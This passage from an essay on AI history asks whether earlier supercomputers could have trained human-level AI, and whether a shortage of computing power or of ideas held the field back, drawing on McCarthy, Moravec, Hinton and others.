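| 10⁸ FLOP/s | 12.5 years | 16 hours | 4 minutes |

In every row, a machine fast enough to run the learner at human speed can educate it in 20 years or less. The education takes 20 years × *r* ÷ *S*, where *r* is the speed needed to run the learner at human speed and *S* is the machine's speed, so it takes longer than 20 years only if *S* is less than *r*. Byrnes similarly concludes that if his gaming PC can run an AGI, and the ratio is about 20, it can also train one from scratch.

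For such a learner, the distinction between running and training matters much less. A defender of the old claims can no longer say that the machines were fast enough and only the training was out of reach. If a suitable program could run on a Cray-1 at human speed, people who knew the method could also have trained it within a couple of decades, and a project with several Crays might have met the ten-year limit. McCarthy's whole sentence would then be right, including "if only we knew how to program them". Reducing the compute needed for training would not support his claim if no such program could run on a Cray-1.

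The ratio matters less for home computers, because laboratories had much faster machines for training. The Pentium II that EXO Labs used did about 3 × 10⁷ useful operations a second. Training a learner that needed all of that speed would take 20 years on the PC and about five hours on ASCI Red. Even with GPT-3's ratio of 2,800, ASCI Red would need only a month. But the Cray-1 was the fastest computer of its time, so a program that needed all its speed to run could not have been trained on a faster one. A low ratio would therefore help McCarthy's claim more than Yudkowsky's.

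Experience would not be hard to supply if the learner could learn from text alone. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in twenty years, roughly twice the size of the British National Corpus, and fifty typists could copy that many from books in a year. A faster computer would not speed up a learner that had to handle objects and talk to people, because the objects would still move and the people would still talk at their usual speed.

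Memory is a bigger obstacle. In a later correction to his post, Byrnes says he had confused how much a brain knows with how much memory it needs for learning. He now suspects that a learner has to keep track of a huge number of guesses about the world, almost all of them false, until evidence shows which few are worth keeping. This would explain why developers get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one. Cannell, who thinks the brain has far more capacity than Byrnes does, expects that training an AGI would take about a thousand graphics processors rather than one, because of the memory required. In that case, a machine could be fast enough to train the learner but have too little memory to do so, even if the finished program would fit.

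The brain is the only known learner with a ratio near 20 and human abilities, and it may need as much as 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that upper estimate, a Cray-1 is 600,000 times slower than the brain and would take a week to compute one second of thought. Someone who cites the brain as proof that learning can take little compute has to explain why a learner with the same ratio could run on a machine that slow.

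## Whether the ideas could have been found without more computing

All the training times so far assume that somebody already knows the method. Discovery adequacy also requires that people of the time would have found it. Nobody could have trained GPT-2, a model of today's kind, in ten years on the computers of 1986, so people with those computers could not have discovered a way to do it. It remains open whether people could have discovered one on the faster machines from ASCI Red onwards, or whether people with older machines could have found a different method that needed less computing.

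### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued for most of his career that AI advances when its researchers get faster computers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he supported this with a history of the machines that AI laboratories used. In the late 1950s the laboratories had the largest computers available, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. After that, their budgets per machine shrank about as fast as computing got cheaper. Researchers shared PDP-10s with just under 1 MIPS in the 1970s, bought 1 MIPS VAX computers for $100,000 in the early 1980s, and had 1 MIPS Sun-3 workstations for $10,000 a few years later. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program did not increase.

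The computing power available to each program then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. During those years, programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

Moravec noticed that programming methods changed as computers got faster. At about 10 MIPS, programs became good at reading printed text, using hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. He explained that a finely handcrafted program gets the best results at 1 MIPS, but a faster machine can evaluate so many hypotheses that a learning program sets the details better than a programmer can. If Moravec was right, McCarthy expected people to write the program partly because of the computers he had.

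Chess was the main exception to the 1 MIPS rule, because its prestige attracted sponsors with large machines. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, 6,000 times what an ordinary AI program had in 1998. Faster machines did bring progress on chess, where the method was already known. But Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, so better ideas could have brought the same progress on much smaller machines.

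### The forecast for the 2020s

Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030, and computers suitable for humanlike robots to appear in the 2020s.

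The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec predicted. dynomight notes that some single graphics processors now almost match BlueGene/L, and an H100's peak speed is ten times Moravec's figure. The comparison is loose because these chips do one kind of arithmetic very fast, while he was counting general instructions. AI with broad abilities arrived in the same decade, but as language models in data centres rather than the robots he described.

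He also foresaw that training would be separate from use. Manufacturers would train programs on supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in a robot, and copy the results into every robot. His ratio was too low, since a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts three months needs 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 130,000 times his estimate for a brain.

The forecast is less impressive alongside his earlier ones. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) expected a million dollars to buy the power of a human brain within ten years. By his later prices, a million dollars in the mid-1980s bought a hundred 1 MIPS workstations, about one ten-thousandth of the computing power he had predicted. Moravec (2004) reports in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his estimate of the brain's computing power also rose a hundredfold over the years.

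Chess no longer supports the higher estimate, either. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would match Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS. If we use Stockfish's 68 MIPS instead, the same reasoning implies that Kasparov applied less than a millionth of his brain's power.

### McCarthy's answer in 1976

Moravec recalled that McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, wrote that existing computers were sufficient and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

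Moravec replied in his 1976 essay that slow computers were distorting the research. People were looking for methods that needed little computation, even without evidence that such methods existed. With more power, they could try competing schemes and use the results to improve them. He compared this to flight, where someone with a strong enough engine can get a bad wing into the air and learn aerodynamics from it. He also accused influential researchers of treating AI like theoretical physics, as if they could find its laws by pure thought and then easily build the machine. He noted that rocket pioneers had not waited for universal laws of rocket construction.

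In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy replied that there was no guarantee the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times as much processing power. His doubt looks justified, because an H100 has about the peak speed of a billion PDP-10s, and nobody has made the AI programs of 1976 intelligent by running them on an H100.

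McCarthy also used Moravec's own figures to argue against him. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known and were just too slow to use. By his figures, a PDP-10 would need about 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to process one image as fully as the human visual system does. McCarthy observed that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, somebody could have demonstrated it on a single picture.

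McCarthy repeated that the computers of 1976, programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power" that Moravec wanted. So he still held that these computers could run an AI, but was willing to give up the claim that they were the best machines for discovering how to build one.

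### Ideas that came before their machines

MIT FutureTech argues that a lack of computing held AI back more than a lack of ideas did, because many of the ideas are old. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed how to predict text from the letters or words before it, and defined the measure of error that developers still use. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron that learns, and by 1962 he was discussing networks with many layers. Several people found early versions of backpropagation, the method that computes the backward pass, well before the field adopted it in the mid-1980s. On this account, faster computers would also have brought the remaining ideas sooner, because impressive results would have shown which directions were promising and attracted people and money.

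Shannon did not need a computer to think of generating statistical English, but he could not find out how far the idea would go. He produced his samples by hand, opening a book at random to find which word came next, and stopped at pairs of words because going further would have taken an enormous amount of labour.

MIT FutureTech also quotes a remark in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) that the speed of ordinary computers kept neural networks small. But the quotation omits the second half of the sentence, where Widrow and Lehr add that even small networks had tackled "some surprisingly difficult problems". Networks with fewer than 150 artificial neurons had controlled simulated vehicles, generated speech and detected undersea mines.

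Ideas also played a larger part in the rest of their history. In the early 1960s Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford worked with units that add up weighted inputs and output either +1 or −1. One such unit can compute 14 of the 16 logical functions of two inputs. The other two need more than one unit, so the group tried to find a rule for training several layers. They failed, and spent most of the next twenty years on signal processing.

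Their units had an abrupt step in the output, which is unsuitable for backpropagation because a slight change to a weight usually leaves the output the same, giving no indication of which direction is better. Backpropagation networks replaced the step with a smooth curve. Devising this change takes a little calculus and no computer. However, the step takes less computation, which may have made it more attractive on slow machines.

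Paul Werbos developed backpropagation in 1971 and published it in his doctoral thesis in 1974, but hardly anyone noticed. David Parker rediscovered it in 1982. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams then found it again and made it widely known. Widrow and Lehr attribute their success largely to how clearly they presented it. Fifteen years passed between the invention and its general use, and for much of that time people didn't use it because they had not heard of it.

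### Failures that nobody could interpret

By the 1990s most machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation for networks with many layers. In *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, a set of slides from 2015, Hinton wrote that "we all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed". He listed four real reasons:

- the labelled data sets were thousands of times too small;
- the computers were millions of times too slow;
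- researchers chose the starting weights badly;
- they used the wrong curve for the output of each unit.

These numbers are rough. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he had said that datasets were hundreds of times too small and computers thousands of times too slow.

Two of the four reasons concern simple ideas. The usual S-shaped curve has a slope of at most a quarter. The backward pass multiplies the correction by that slope at every layer, so after ten layers the correction is at most about a millionth of its original size, unless large weights make up for it. Working this out requires only pen and paper, and Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in a student thesis in 1991. The later remedy is a function that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 wherever the unit is active.

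Better starting weights and a better curve would not have made up for a shortage of computing by a factor of thousands, but the shortage made it harder to see that these improvements were needed. When a small network fails, the method may be wrong, the network may be too small, or the programmer may have made a poor choice. Telling these apart takes many trials. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville write in their textbook *Deep Learning*, quoted in Goodreads' *Deep Learning Quotes*, that algorithms from the 1980s work quite well, but that this was not apparent around 2006, perhaps simply because experimenting with them took too much computation.

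The same shortage also led people to pursue ideas they turned out not to need. In 2006 Hinton's group revived many-layered networks by training one layer at a time before applying backpropagation. In his 2015 slides, Hinton said that this step isn't necessary for backpropagation to work, and that it mainly helps when there is little labelled data for the size of the network.

Special machines built for neural networks were also too slow. Danny Hillis, a co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, recalled in an interview with Web of Stories that users ran neural networks on its Connection Machine in the 1980s, but that the machine was thousands of times too slow.

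### What it takes to test an idea

Many ideas behind current language models came from experiments that were small for their time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading open models and adds up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. Nine needed almost no compute because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2 could have developed about half of the 36. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, including every comparison model, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight processors.

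The table shows how long four of these sets of experiments would have taken on earlier supercomputers, at the same speeds as before.

| Innovation | FLOP | Cray-2 (1986) | ASCI Red (1997) | BlueGene/L (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into common pieces | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 150 years | 3 months | 9 hours |
| AdamW, a rule for correcting weights | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 300 years | 6 months | 17 hours |
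| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 670 years | 14 months | 40 hours |
| RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 2,300 years | 4 years | 6 days |

These figures could be too low because Barnett could not count failed experiments or the earlier work on which each paper built. They could also be too high because they are based on the computing researchers used, which may be more than they needed, and researchers with less would have run smaller tests. For example, Philip Gage published byte-pair encoding in 1994 as a way of compressing files, which takes no training. The 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP went into showing that it improves translation.

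Small tests can mislead, though. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM shrinks as the training run gets smaller. A researcher with a Cray-1 who had thought of the transformer would have seen at most a modest advantage, and might reasonably have attributed it to tuning. The PDP-11 experiment shows that a transformer can learn on such a machine, but it gives no reason to prefer transformers to other networks.

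In 2020, Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI used experiments to derive a rule for balancing the size of a model against the amount of training text. The rule was wrong, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small models the team had used, even though the team had far more computing than any laboratory had in 2005.

Developers can now automate part of the search, which takes still more computing. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) reports that an automated search for better ways to train language models takes thousands of processor-hours, even though it tests most proposals on small samples of the data. If the processors are H100s running at 40% of peak, a thousand processor-hours is 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than it took to train GPT-2. ASCI Red would have needed 40 years to do that much computing. A person with good judgement can skip many of those trials, but the figure gives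 some idea of how much computing it takes to replace that judgement.

### A computer that nobody used for this

BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-2 in about six weeks in 2005. It didn't, and dynomight considers two obvious explanations: nobody had invented the transformer and related methods, and the laboratory that owned the machine cared about nuclear weapons. Both are true, but they leave open why nobody had invented the methods and why nobody had built such a machine for language.

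dynomight's answer is that nobody knew what they would get. When the United States decided in 1961 to land on the moon, its engineers knew the physics and everyone knew that success would be magnificent. In 2000, researchers did not know how to improve language models much, what a better one would cost, how long it would take or how good it would be. They therefore moved in small steps. Cheaper computing allowed more experiments, good results brought in people and money, and these produced more ideas and larger experiments.

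To separate knowledge of the result from knowledge of the method, dynomight imagines that civilisation collapses and that a thousand years later our descendants regain the technology of 2005. They have forgotten everything about language models except that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train statistical models on huge amounts of text and make them useful for generating text. dynomight calls it debatable whether they would build one with 2005 computers or wait for those of 2018, but thinks they would do it earlier than we did.

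That seems right, but the message reveals more than how much there is to gain. The descendants would also learn from it to use statistics rather than handwritten rules, to train on ordinary text and to expect gains from scale. Many experts in 2005 would have disputed at least one of these points. The descendants would still have to find a network that improves with scale, and one training run would occupy their best computer for weeks. If they had only the Cray-2s of 1986, they would learn from the message only that they needed to build better computers.

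A demonstration has the same effect as the message and is more convincing. dynomight concludes that hiding technical details does little to keep AI out of the wrong hands, because the demonstration prompts everyone else to invest. The LSTM had a similar history on a smaller scale. Hinton told the investment firm Radical Ventures that ten years passed before Alex Graves convinced many sceptics by using it to read Arabic handwriting.

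### The case for thought

Someone who thinks AI was short of ideas rather than computing can accept most of this history but reverse the cause and effect. On this view, AI programs had 1 MIPS because earlier programs had disappointed and nobody would pay for more. Oil companies and intelligence agencies had much larger computers throughout those years, and even Moravec says AI researchers stayed at 1 MIPS partly from habit. With a really good idea, they could have gotten better machines, as chess researchers did.

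Researchers willing to wait can also test an idea on a slow computer. McCarthy's two-day image and LeCun's three-day training run in 1989 are examples. Mathematicians knew the principle behind backpropagation long before computers existed, and engineers were using it in control theory by the 1960s. Applying it to neural networks required only thought, and Werbos did so in 1971.

Organisations with plenty of computing have missed good ideas too. Google invented the transformer and had far more computers than OpenAI, but OpenAI was the first to train a model like GPT-3. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point about insects, according to AI Impacts. On Moravec's scale, a 100 MIPS computer has the power of a housefly, and desktop computers passed that speed in the 1990s. Yet Hanson doubts that programmers could solve all the small, messy problems that an insect solves.

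These are good reasons to reject the view that hardware produces ideas by itself. They are weaker evidence that thought could have replaced the experiments. Werbos's idea was right, but so many others looked just as promising that hardly anyone had reason to choose it. Google's researchers also lacked an experimental result more than a concept, since training a larger transformer takes no new theory. Moravec himself found the view that only concepts were missing more plausible for reasoning than for vision and hearing. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he called it "preposterous" for those senses because the raw data alone can overwhelm a computer.

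### Evidence that could separate the two views

If a shortage of ideas held AI back, important ideas should have gone into use soon after someone thought of them, whatever the hardware. If a shortage of computing did, people should have found the ideas early, perhaps several times, and left them unused until computers were powerful enough to show their value. Text prediction, many-layered networks and the LSTM mostly follow the second pattern. Backpropagation follows it only in part, because small networks could have shown its value in the 1970s if more people had known of it. But this record is biased towards the second view because it leaves out ideas that nobody has had, such as any undiscovered method that would make a Cray-1 intelligent.

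In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that algorithms in many fields had improved at roughly the same rate as hardware. Programs for one production-planning problem became 43 million times faster in 15 years, with processors contributing a factor of 1,000 and algorithms a factor of 43,000. He suggested that there are always plenty of ideas for better algorithms and that faster computers let people explore more of them. He proposed a test of this explanation that does not depend on picking out famous ideas. If the explanation is right, algorithms that do one step after another should have improved more slowly once processors stopped getting much faster at single tasks, while algorithms that do many steps at once should have kept improving.

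Language models fit the prediction. The transformer, unlike the LSTM, can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, and Hinton says that it works much better on current computers. Stockfish's developers kept finding improvements after gains in processor speed had slowed, but they did so by playing games on thousands of volunteers' processors at once, so parallel hardware still helped them find the improvements.

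Hanson later added that people may already have known better algorithms that are only useful on large machines. This would produce the same pattern even if no one had explored more ideas. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing when people first had each idea as well as when it became useful. By that standard, the transformer, which appeared in 2017, is better evidence that computing helps people find ideas than Shannon's text prediction, which dates from 1948.
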